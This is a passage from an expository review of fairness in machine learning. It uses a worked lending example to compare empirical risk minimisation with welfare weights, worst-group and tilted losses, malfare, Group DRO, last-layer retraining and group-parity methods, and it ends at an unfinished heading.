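Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, take a model's classifications as given and look for the welfare weights that would make them optimal. In their framework, people benefit from receiving a good, such as loan money, and not from a correct prediction. A planner has a fixed budget of the good, and each extra unit is worth less to a person who already has more.

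Their first proposition states that for any classifications that solve a loss-minimisation task, there are welfare weights under which the planner would choose the same allocation. The second gives the weights:

$$w_i = \frac{k}{m_i}$$

Here *mᵢ* is how much person *i* would gain from one more dollar, and the budget determines the constant *k*. The proof uses a standard argument from economics. If moving a dollar from one person to another would increase the weighted sum, the planner would move it. At the optimum, an extra dollar therefore adds the same amount to the sum whoever gets it, so *wᵢmᵢ* equals *k* for everyone.

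Suppose the lender gives one applicant $20,000 and another $5,000, and each applicant's utility is the logarithm of the amount. An extra dollar then adds 1/20,000 to the first applicant's utility and 1/5,000 to the second's. A planner would choose these loans if they counted the first applicant's utility four times as heavily as the second's, which means weights of 0.8 and 0.2 if the weights add up to 1.

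The existence of weights under which an ERM model maximises welfare is not an argument for the model, because weights of this kind can rationalise biased and unbiased rules alike. Their calculation does not depend on the allocation having come from minimising a loss. If a prejudiced lender gave every member of group 1 half as much as an otherwise identical member of group 0, the same formula would give members of group 0 twice the weight, and the lender's rule would also maximise welfare.

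The result is weaker still for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose three applicants would gain 1, 2 and 4 from a loan and the lender can approve only one. The formula gives them weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which makes every weighted gain 4/7. The planner would be equally happy to approve any of them, so the weights are compatible with the lender's choice but don't explain it.

Kasy and Abebe derive a version that avoids these ties by giving each approval a cost. A person's weight must be above the cost divided by their expected gain if the lender approves them, and below it if the lender refuses. If a loan costs $1,000 to provide, approving someone who would gain $4,000 implies a weight above 0.25. Refusing someone who would gain $2,000 implies a weight below 0.5, so the lender could still weight both people equally. But refusing someone who would gain $8,000 implies a weight below 0.125, so the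 lender must value that person's gains less than the approved person's.

The weights are more useful for criticising a rule than for defending it. Hu and Chen show that stricter parity constraints can leave both groups worse off, and they want people to examine the implied weights and judge whether they are fair. Kasy and Abebe interpret the weights as a measure of how much social power different people have. Both uses require an estimate of what each person would gain, and errors in that estimate make the weights wrong.

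### What ERM shares with utilitarianism

ERM adds up losses across people and utilitarianism adds up welfare, so in both, small benefits to many can outweigh a large harm to a few. It makes no difference to either total who bears the harm. If two people in the data swapped features and labels, ERM would return the same model. Neither total depends on how evenly it is spread, unlike social welfare functions that give priority to the worst-off.

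But utilitarianism includes a theory of the good. Utilitarians may disagree about whether well-being is happiness or getting what one wants, but they agree that well-being is what should be added up. ERM has no such theory. It minimises whatever loss an engineer chooses, and engineers often choose one for mathematical convenience. Under squared loss, an error of 0.8 counts as much as 16 errors of 0.2, while under absolute loss it counts as much as four. Switching losses changes whose errors the model reduces, even though nothing about anyone's well-being has changed. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* itself notes that a utilitarian need not equate utility with negative loss.

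Minimising average error also takes less into account than maximising welfare does. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) examines machine learning from the standpoint of consequentialism, the broader view that only outcomes matter morally. A consequentialist has to consider everyone an action affects and all its consequences, including distant ones. The loss measures only the difference between predictions and labels, and only for the people in the dataset.

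Card and Smith use three lending decisions to illustrate how much minimising average error leaves out. A person whose relative asks for a loan could instead lend the money to someone in greater need. A bank executive who sets a lending policy affects the bank's employees and its financial health as well as its customers. A legislator who regulates banks has to anticipate that they will pursue their own interests within the letter of the law. Research on fairness in machine learning has mostly studied the bank's decision and ignored the wider context.

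A loan can also have good or bad long-term effects. It might pay for an education or a business that transforms the borrower's life, but easy credit can end in financial ruin, as it did for many people in the subprime mortgage crisis. A consequentialist would also consider the option of using no automated system, whereas ERM compares only the candidate models.

Card and Smith don't think replacing the loss with true well-being would solve the problem. Well-being is hard to measure and compare between people, and even harder to estimate for situations that haven't happened. A simple sum of well-being also makes an equal society and a very unequal one count as equally good if their totals match. They conclude that no measure of value is universally acceptable, and that arguing for a particular one is a political act.

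This is a serious difficulty for training models to maximise welfare, but it isn't a reason to prefer plain accuracy, which also involves a choice of values and weights. Rosenfeld and Xu propose that a social planner, such as a government, choose the weights openly. Kasy and Abebe ask who gets to choose the objective, and connect that question to who owns and controls data.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, so assessing its harms requires looking at the organisations and politics around it. The hospital study described earlier partly supports him, since doctors made most of the final enrolment decisions. But changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores, so a choice made in training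 can affect who is likely to get help.

### When a proxy lowers the sum

ERM uses a proxy whenever doing so lowers total loss, even if it makes predictions worse for some people. In the original district example, adding district to a model that predicts 15% for everyone affects the four sets of applicants differently.

| | People | True risk | Prediction | Change in expected loss per person | Decision at 15% cutoff |
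|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, north | 800 | 20% | 15% → 18% | −0.0021 | Refuse |
| Group 1, south | 200 | 20% | 15% → 12% | +0.0039 | Approve |
| Group 0, north | 200 | 10% | 15% → 18% | +0.0039 | Refuse |
| Group 0, south | 800 | 10% | 15% → 12% | −0.0021 | Approve |

Predictions become more accurate for 1,600 people and less accurate for 400, and the average loss falls. The model's weight on district depends on counting everyone's errors equally. If the errors of the 400 counted double, the weight would fall from 0.06 to about 0.03, and if they counted four times as much, it would fall to zero.

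More accurate predictions also don't necessarily improve outcomes for the people concerned. The estimates for the 800 people in group 1 in the north become more accurate, and as a result they all lose their loans, although 640 would have repaid. Their neighbours in group 0 lose their loans because their estimates become less accurate.

With the dollar values from the loan example, using district raises the lender's profit by $300,000, because it avoids 180 defaults and gives up 820 loans that borrowers would have repaid. The same refusals cost applicants $2.2 million in total, so the proxy lowers the average loss but reduces the combined welfare of lender and applicants by $1.9 million. It would increase their combined welfare if a default cost a borrower more than about $16,600 instead of $6,000. ERM would return the same model either way, because the lender's data doesn't include the cost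 of default to the borrower.

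## What changes when the average is replaced by another aggregate?

An average over people is also an average over groups, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. If group *g* supplies *n_g* of the *n* training examples and has a mean loss of *R_g*, ERM minimises

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, R_g$$

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) attributes ERM's weaker performance on minorities to this weighting. The model can rely heavily on a feature that predicts well for a large group, even if that feature is misleading for a small one.

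Suppose the lender is choosing between two rules. Rule 1 relies on postcode, which predicts default well for 90% of borrowers and badly for the other 10%. Rule 2 mostly ignores postcode. For simplicity, everyone in a group has the same loss.

| | Loss, majority (90%) | Loss, minority (10%) | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.40 |
| Rule 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.20 |

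ERM picks rule 1. Compared with rule 2, rule 1 lowers each majority borrower's loss by 0.05 and raises each minority borrower's loss by 0.20. Rule 2 would have the lower average loss only if the minority made up more than a fifth of the data.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

One alternative is to judge a model only by the group it serves worst:

$$\min_{f}\; \max_{g}\; R_g(f)$$

This criterion picks rule 2, whatever the group sizes. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* connects it to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would accept only inequalities that benefited the worst-off. The group version is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them, because each group's loss is still an average.

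Minimising only the worst-off group's loss can make predictions worse for other groups when one group's outcomes are harder to predict. In the original district example, group 1 defaults at 20%. Even predicting exactly 20% for its members gives a squared loss of 0.16, because nobody can tell which fifth will default. The equivalent minimum for group 0, which defaults at 10%, is 0.09. The worst-group criterion therefore amounts to minimising group 1's loss, which means predicting 20% for everyone. The weight on district falls from 0.06 to 0, but the model now overestimates the risk of everyone in group 0 by 10 percentage points, and a lender with a 15% cutoff would refuse every applicant.

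### The tilted loss

The tilted loss is a compromise between the average and the maximum. For a chosen number λ above zero, it is

$$L_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\lambda \ell_i}\right)$$

The exponential gives large losses more than proportional weight. As λ approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the average, which is the utilitarian objective if loss measures harm. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the largest individual loss, which is the Rawlsian objective. In the example, the chosen rule changes at a λ of about 4.46.

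| λ | Tilted loss, rule 1 | Tilted loss, rule 2 | Choice | Minority's share of the weight under rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.130 | 0.155 | Rule 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.134 | 0.155 | Rule 1 | 13% |
| 4.46 | 0.156 | 0.156 | Tie | 30% |
| 10 | 0.207 | 0.156 | Rule 2 | 69% |
| 50 | 0.354 | 0.165 | Rule 2 | Almost 100% |

The last column shows how the tilt works during training. Models usually learn by repeated small adjustments, and under the tilted loss each person's influence on the next adjustment is proportional to exp(λℓᵢ). People with high losses gain influence without the lender needing to know which group they belong to.

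*From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* interprets λ as risk aversion. Someone who has to choose a model before becoming a random member of the dataset will choose the one that minimises the tilted loss if they have constant absolute risk aversion of degree λ. The mathematics doesn't determine how risk-averse this person should be.

The formula also has a group version, which replaces each person's loss with a group's mean loss and averages over groups, so every group starts with equal weight. In the example, this version selects rule 2 at every λ, since even the plain average of the two group losses is lower for rule 2 (0.175) than for rule 1 (0.25).

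The paper tested the individual version with logistic regression on five datasets. Raising λ lowered the largest individual loss but raised the average loss in the COMPAS data and in a dataset on crime in American communities. It made little difference in the other three. When the paper grouped the COMPAS defendants by race, a higher λ narrowed the gap between the average loss and the worst group's loss, but raised both. Protecting the worst-off individuals can therefore leave every racial group worse off on average.

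### Malfare

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, approaches the choice from the other end, by asking what properties a measure of total harm should have. Cousins calls such a measure malfare, the counterpart of welfare. If group *g* has a weight *w_g*, such as its share of the population, malfare is

$$M_p = \left(\sum_g w_g\, R_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1$$

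With *p* = 1 and weights equal to group sizes, malfare is the average loss that ERM minimises. As *p* grows, malfare approaches the worst group's loss. In the example, the rule that minimises malfare changes from rule 1 to rule 2 at a *p* of about 1.93.

Cousins derives the formula from axioms, most of them standard in welfare economics. Malfare should rise when a group's loss rises, change smoothly, and stay the same if groups swap labels. A group with the same loss under two models shouldn't affect which model ranks higher, and multiplying every loss by the same number should multiply malfare by that number. If every group has a loss of 1, malfare should be 1. Cousins proves that only power means, the family that includes this formula, satisfy all of these axioms. Under a further axiom, evening out losses without changing their average must not increase malfare, which requires *p* to be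 at least 1.

Working with losses directly matters because these formulas need non-negative numbers. A loss with no upper limit, such as the logarithmic loss used in language models, generally can't be turned into a non-negative utility without changing which model is best.

The four aggregates differ in which of these properties they have. In the table, the tilted loss weights groups by size, as in the worked example.

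| Property | Average | Worst group | Tilted loss | Malfare, *p* between 1 and ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering any group's loss is an improvement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A group with the same loss under both models can't affect their ranking | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doubling every loss leaves the ranking unchanged | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding the same amount to every loss leaves the ranking unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
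| Narrowing a gap at the same average is an improvement | No, it makes no difference | Not always, but never a harm | Yes | Yes |

In the two middle rows, the choice of rule depends on how the lender measures loss. With λ = 4, minimising the tilted loss selects rule 1, but it selects rule 2 if the lender measures the same losses on a scale with numbers twice as large. Changing the scale this way doesn't affect the choice under malfare. With *p* = 2, minimising malfare narrowly selects rule 2, but adding 0.10 to everyone's loss under both rules switches the choice to rule 1. An engineer who uses either measure has to decide whether ratios or differences between losses matter morally.

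*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) presents the choice of aggregate as a game. One player designs a society, and an opponent then decides whose life the designer will lead. If the opponent can choose anyone, the designer should protect the worst-off person. Restricting the opponent's choice gives milder objectives, including the average and measures between the average and the worst case. This partly answers the objection, which the paper credits to Robert Nozick, that Rawls's reasoning is too risk-averse.

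### Results on image benchmarks

These objectives can change the model that training selects, but a neural network may still use a proxy. Researchers usually test this with spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but aren't part of what the model should recognise. In the Waterbirds benchmark, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is sex, because very few of the blond people are men. Each benchmark has four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature.

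The standard method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks in 2020. It gives each group a weight *q_g* and updates the weights throughout training, as *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) sets out:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta R_g}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\, e^{\eta R_{h}}}$$

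The number η controls how fast the weights change. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.10 and 0.40, one update with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.43 and 0.57. Training then updates the network to reduce the weighted loss, and the cycle repeats. Early in training, the method is sensitive to the network's random starting point and to noisy minority examples, so in the same paper the weights stay equal for an initial period.

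Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation. It trains the whole network by ERM, then freezes the earlier layers and refits only the last one on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer predicts the label from a weighted sum of them, much like the linear models discussed earlier.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares these methods with Just Train Twice, which trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table shows worst-group and average accuracy in per cent.

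| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 83.8 | 89.3 | 81.5 | 88.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2 | 97.0 | 80.7 | 90.6 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 92.6 |

On CelebA, Group DRO raises the worst group's accuracy by 41.6 percentage points and lowers the average by 2.3. Blond men make up about 1% of the data, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose about one point of average accuracy.

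### Whether the features change

Last-layer retraining deliberately leaves the features unchanged. It works because ERM has usually learned both the feature that matters and the spurious one, but relies too heavily on the spurious one in the last layer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method had seemed to work even without balanced data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training set and the data for refitting. Refitting brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original set. Two recent variants that seemed not to need group labels also balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that were hard for the first model.

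Equal numbers aren't always best, though. On MultiNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

Group DRO trains the whole network, so it could in principle learn different features. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested this on CelebA by freezing the earlier layers of trained networks and fitting a new last layer on the original, unbalanced data. If Group DRO had removed the information about sex, the new layer could not have relied on it again.

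| How the network was trained | Worst-group accuracy | With a new last layer, unbalanced data | After 30 more rounds of ERM | Accuracy of predicting sex from the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% | 93.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% | 92.5% |
| Group DRO with a penalty on the features | 88.0% | 64.1% | 44.4% | 72.2% |

When Deng and colleagues fitted a new last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was roughly 79% to 84% for all the networks they tested, including those trained by ERM. Group DRO's advantage over ERM almost disappeared, and sex was nearly as easy to predict from Group DRO's features as from ERM's. This suggests that the methods learn similar features and differ mostly in how much weight they give them.

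The evidence comes from one dataset, with three training runs per method. Deng and colleagues also caution that a feature's presence doesn't prove the original model used it, and that the new last layer might do badly for reasons unrelated to sex.

The penalty in the table's last row does change the features, by pulling together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. It made sex harder to predict, but further ERM training still removed nearly all of the gain in worst-group accuracy. The penalty also removed other information, reducing the accuracy of predicting whether someone wore lipstick from 88.4% to 67.8%, and heavy make-up from 85.5% to 70.2%.

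In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) point to the penalty on squared weights described earlier as another reason, besides group size, that a last layer relies on spurious features. If one feature varies five times as much as another, it needs a weight only one fifth as large to have the same effect on the score, and the penalty on that weight is one twenty-fifth as large. Spurious features such as backgrounds often vary a lot.

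The remedy is whitening, which rescales the features and removes the correlations between them so that no direction has this advantage. It requires no group labels, and Holstege and colleagues found that it improved robustness on standard benchmarks even though the loss was still a plain average. They also note that changing only the last layer is sometimes not enough.

### Missing labels and small groups

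Worst-group training and malfare minimisation require each example's group label during training, although the finished model doesn't need it. *FairDropout* (2025) notes that collecting these labels by hand can be prohibitively expensive for large datasets.

Guessing group membership can work fairly well. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that flagged about twice as many Waterbirds examples as the minority groups contained. Retraining with these guesses still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, and accuracy on the majority groups fell by only one or two points. But this was a single run on one dataset.

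*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used harder conditions, closer to those in medicine. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. An automated tool for finding the groups struggled with the severe imbalance and with complex features.

Group DRO can fail on small groups even when the labels are correct. A large network can memorise a group of eight images, bringing the group's training loss close to zero without learning anything that applies to new cases. Because the loss is so low, Group DRO then gives the group no extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this by penalising large network weights heavily, stopping training early and adding a term *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the group's size and *C* is a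 constant the engineer chooses. This term is seven times as large for a group of eight as for a group of 392, the size of a majority group in some of these datasets.

Choosing settings such as *C* requires validation data, and with only two images in a group, the group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender conclude that this scarcity makes model selection unreliable. Cousins's 2021 paper gives a formula for how far malfare measured on a sample can be from its true value. If the model is fixed in advance, losses are between 0 and 1, and each of four groups has 1,000 examples, the error is at most 0.05 with 95% probability. With eight examples per group, the limit is 0.56, and with two it is above 1, which is larger than any possible error.

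A small group in the training data may also be unrepresentative. Jo and colleagues trained models on blond men without glasses and tested them on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 59.8%, from 89.3% in the ordinary test. Their method, which also protects against shifts within each group, reached 72.1%.

### Wrong labels

None of these objectives distinguishes a badly served person from a person with a wrong label, since both have high losses. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* observes that a Rawlsian designer can't discard outliers as noise, because they determine how good the model is. The tilted loss and Just Train Twice give more weight to examples with high losses or errors, so they may amplify the effect of wrong labels.

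The Waterbirds dataset mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%.

If the errors in the records all run against one group, worst-group training can do more harm than ERM. In the biased version of the lender's data, both groups truly default at 10%, but the records show 20% for group 1. Group 1 therefore looks harder to predict, and the worst-group model again predicts 20% for everyone. ERM's model overestimates risk by 5 percentage points on average, while the worst-group model overestimates it by 10 for every applicant, including members of group 0, whose records were correct. The worst-group model's loss on true defaults is 0.1000, compared with 0.0934 for the ERM model that uses district.

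## What do group-parity methods change in the learned model?

Worst-group training and malfare change how a model's losses are combined, but neither requires equal rates across groups. Group-parity methods target the gap in rates between groups, pushing the model towards demographic parity, equal opportunity or separation. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) sorts these methods by whether they change the training data, the training objective or the finished model's decisions.

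### Data, training objective and cutoffs

Some methods that work on the data relabel examples or alter proxy features. Reweighting leaves features and labels alone and changes how much each example counts. In its usual form, an example from group *a* with label *y* gets the weight

$$\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a, y)}$$

In the original district example, defaulters from group 1 make up 10% of the data. They would make up 7.5% if default were unrelated to group, so each counts as 0.75 of a person. Each defaulter from group 0 counts as 1.5 people. Both groups then have a weighted default rate of 15% in both districts, so ERM predicts 15% for everyone and the weight on district falls from 0.06 to 0.

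Other methods change the training objective. They minimise average loss as before, but only among models whose gap between groups is no larger than a tolerance ε. Yes-or-no decisions jump as a model's weights change, which makes such a limit hard to train with, so engineers often limit something smoother. Hu and Chen study a constraint that Zafar and colleagues proposed, on the covariance between group membership and score:

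$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (A_i - \bar{A})\, f(x_i)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

In the district example, this covariance is 0.15 times the weight on district, so it starts at 0.009. Setting ε to 0.0045 halves the weight from 0.06 to 0.03, and setting ε to 0 removes the weight. A related method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict group membership from the first model's output and penalises the first model when the second succeeds.

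The last approach keeps the model and changes the cutoffs, for example by approving members of one group with scores above 60% and members of another with scores above 45%. The lender then has to know each applicant's group when it decides. Methods that change the training data or the objective can use group membership only in training and produce a model that doesn't take group as an input. Methods that do this are called disparate learning processes.

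### Why separate cutoffs cost the least accuracy

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) prove in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that using a separate cutoff for each group is the most accurate way to reach demographic parity. If an applicant will repay with probability *p*, approving is correct with probability *p* and refusing is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so approving instead of refusing changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2*p* − 1. A lender that has to approve a fixed share of a group therefore does best by approving the members with the highest *p*, which amounts to a cutoff. Groups with different repayment chances usually need different cutoffs to have equal approval rates.

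Suppose five applicants from group A have repayment chances of 90%, 80%, 70%, 55% and 30%, and five from group B have 80%, 60%, 45%, 40% and 20%. A single cutoff of 50% maximises accuracy and approves four from A and two from B.

| Approved | Decisions that change | Expected correct decisions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 from A, 2 from B | None | 7.0 |
| 3 from each | Refuse A's 55%, approve B's 45% | 6.8 |
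| 4 from each | Approve B's 45% and 40% | 6.7 |
| 2 from each | Refuse A's 70% and 55% | 6.5 |

The most accurate way to reach parity is to approve the three people above the cutoff in each group. A group-blind rule that also approves three from each group can match this expected accuracy only if it picks the same six people. Any other selection replaces someone above their group's cutoff with someone below it, which lowers expected accuracy.

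The same argument works when wrong approvals cost more than wrong refusals, and also when the lender only has to narrow the gap. But it depends on the lender knowing everyone's true probability. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative data can make those probabilities hard to estimate, and that their results don't directly apply to some other criteria, including equal opportunity.

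### How a group-blind model reaches parity

If the other features fully reveal group membership, a group-blind model can still infer each person's group and apply separate cutoffs. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses group membership openly. Usually the features reveal group membership only in part, so the model has to rely on whichever features correlate with it.

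In their hiring simulation of 2,000 people, past employers hired on experience alone. Men average 11 years of experience and women 5, and women's hair is about 9.7 units longer on average. A linear model that has to give men and women the same average score must either ignore both features or count each unit of hair length as about 0.62 years of experience. A woman with 12 years of experience and a hair length of 5 then scores 15.1, while a man with 8 years and a hair length of 15 scores 17.3. If the average difference in hair length were half as large, each unit would have to count twice as much, so a weaker proxy needs a larger weight.

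Lipton and colleagues used Zafar and colleagues' method to train a model on the simulated data. The model nearly equalised hiring rates, with women's rate at about 105% of men's. But it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom employers would have hired under the old practice, and hired several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

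Disparate learning processes give employers an incentive to include features with no bearing on the job, because features that predict only group membership make parity easier to reach. An employer could still drop every irrelevant feature, and the paper concedes that few employers would knowingly give a model hair length.

### Graduate admissions and public datasets

The next test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Faculty had judged men and women good enough to admit at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues added discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. (The paper's formula implies three quarters, but a quarter fits the resulting gap better.) The other features, such as country of origin and research interests, revealed gender only weakly, with a proxy strength of 0.59 on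 the scale used earlier.

An ordinary group-blind model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The disparate learning process raised this ratio to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. Among the test applicants, it rejected 43 people whom the group-blind model had admitted. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of male applicants. Many of the people it newly admitted were men whose features resembled women's.

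Separate cutoffs reached a parity ratio of 78.3% at the same accuracy. That is a small improvement, and five women is a small number. The methods differed more in how far they could raise the ratio. Separate cutoffs brought it to about 100% while losing less than one further percentage point of accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues then compared the methods on five public datasets, without adding bias. The table gives the parity ratio for the protected group, with separate cutoffs set to match the accuracy of the disparate learning process.

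| Dataset and protected attribute | Ordinary model | Disparate learning process | Separate cutoffs | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 31% | 29% | 52.9% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Marketing, marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Credit default, gender | 88% | 85% | 100.0% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Employee departures, marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
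| Customer departures, marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% | 0.80 | 0.79 |

On two datasets, the disparate learning process moved the model further from parity, and on the credit data it also reduced accuracy by eight points. These failures may be specific to this method, which relies on an approximation. The proof that no group-blind model can beat the best separate cutoffs for each group at the same approval rates doesn't depend on the method.

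### The best possible group-blind model

More recent theory shows exactly how the best group-blind model uses proxies. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study predictions that are numbers, such as a default risk. They build on a 2024 result by Divol and Gaucher, who found that the most accurate group-blind model under demographic parity depends on two things about each person. One is the ordinary best prediction. The other is

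$$\Delta(x) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid x)}{P(A=1)} - \frac{P(A=0 \mid x)}{P(A=0)}$$

which measures how strongly the person's features point to one group. In the district example, Δ is 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2 in the north and −1.2 in the south. If the features revealed everyone's group, it would be 2 or −2. Generali Lince and colleagues describe the model as implicitly inferring the protected attribute.

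To reach parity, their method matches people whose Δ values have opposite signs and gives them the same prediction. The prediction changes more for the person with the stronger group signal. If someone with a predicted risk of 20% and a Δ of 1.8 is matched with someone at 12% with a Δ of −0.6, both end up at 14%, a change of six points for the first person and two for the second. The adjustment doesn't use the person's actual group, so a member of group 0 who resembles group 1 gets the correction meant for group 1. The short-haired women in the hiring simulation were in much the same position.

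A lender may want to narrow the gap without closing it, and the result depends on how it penalises the remaining gap. A penalty on squared distance moves everyone part of the way. At a penalty strength of 1, the pair ends up at about 15.8% and 13.4%. A penalty on the share of people whose predictions have no exact match in the other group either merges the pair at 14% or leaves both predictions unchanged. The paper links the first penalty to egalitarianism and the second to sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether people have enough. The second link is weak, because merging two predictions doesn't ensure that either person has enough of anything.

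Generali Lince and colleagues tested the method on the grades of 20,649 law students and the crime rates of 1,994 American communities, with race as the protected attribute. The group-blind version's trade-off between error and parity was close to that of a version given everyone's group. Being group-blind therefore reduced average accuracy only slightly, probably because the other features were strong proxies for race, as they were in Ceccon and colleagues' crime data. Guessing each person's group and then applying the group-aware correction worked less well, because wrong guesses left part of the gap in place.

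### Similar scores, different people

A parity target constrains how two groups' rates compare, but not which people get which decision. Krco and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on each of five datasets, then applied several parity methods and recorded whose decision changed. In every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method had it changed by all of them.

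That figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. On a credit dataset, one method changed 0.42% of decisions and another changed 18.41%, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 2.3% even if the second method had changed every decision the first one did. The models' scores were also only loosely similar. Accuracy under the demographic parity methods ranged from 77.0% to 83.2% on the Adult income data and from 62.1% to 73.1% on COMPAS.

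The results from retraining a single method are harder to explain away. Krco and colleagues ran each method ten times and checked which people's decisions changed in every run.

| Method | Adult, average share changed | Adult, changed in all ten runs | COMPAS, average share changed | COMPAS, changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning fair representations (data) | 11.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% | 3.3% |
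| Adversarial debiasing (objective) | 11.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 1.5% |
| Exponentiated gradient (objective) | 18.9% | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.7% |
| Separate cutoffs | 8.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Flipping uncertain decisions | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |

Most parity methods that retrain the model can make a person's outcome depend on the random numbers used in training. Methods that adjust a finished model's decisions are much more stable. Ordinary ERM has the same problem to some degree, since equally accurate models can disagree about individuals.

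The methods also differed in how often they gave favourable predictions. On Adult, men and women received them at similar rates under each method, but the rate was about 17% with fair representations and about 9% when the researchers flipped uncertain decisions. More than 37% of the changes made by exponentiated gradient, and more than 15% of those made by fair representations, didn't narrow the gap, because they moved a woman to the unfavourable outcome or a man to the favourable one. Overall parity also didn't guarantee parity within age groups. Among people under 26, the group with the lower rate of favourable predictions generally had less than half the rate of the other.

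### Changing the order within a group

Separate cutoffs preserve the order of people within each group, while retraining can change it. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) ask in *Reranking Individuals* when such a change makes sense. They assume that everyone has a fair probability of the good outcome, and that a model trained on biased data gives a distorted score. If the distortion never reverses the order of two people in the same group, separate cutoffs on the distorted scores can reproduce every optimal fair decision. For example, if bias lowers all women's scores by 10%, a cutoff of 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women corrects it completely.

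Reordering people within a group therefore makes sense only if the data are biased within that group. The lender's data would be biased in this way if staff sent accounts to debt collectors early only for members of group 1 who lived in the north. Those borrowers would look riskier than equally reliable members of group 1 in the south, and no single cutoff for the group could correct that.

Goethals and colleagues compared rankings before and after applying seven methods from standard software toolkits. On the Adult dataset, adversarial debiasing kept about 89% of pairs of women in their original order. Learning fair representations kept about 50%, as random shuffling would. On data about American law students, the meta fair classifier reversed most of the ranking.

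The most extreme results probably reflect untuned software more than parity, since the researchers used default settings. The fair-representations method gave a favourable prediction to 0.5% of people in Adult and to everyone in a Dutch census dataset. Both outcomes come close to demographic parity, but neither is useful. Changing the order in which a model ranks people doesn't necessarily make the model worse. On Adult, a method that modifies the features kept about 86% of pairs of women in their original order and slightly improved the overall ranking.

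A method can leave the scores intact and still produce decisions that don't follow their order. One standard method for separation flips randomly chosen decisions within each group, so a woman with a high score can be denied a loan while a woman with a lower score gets one.

### Who gains and who loses

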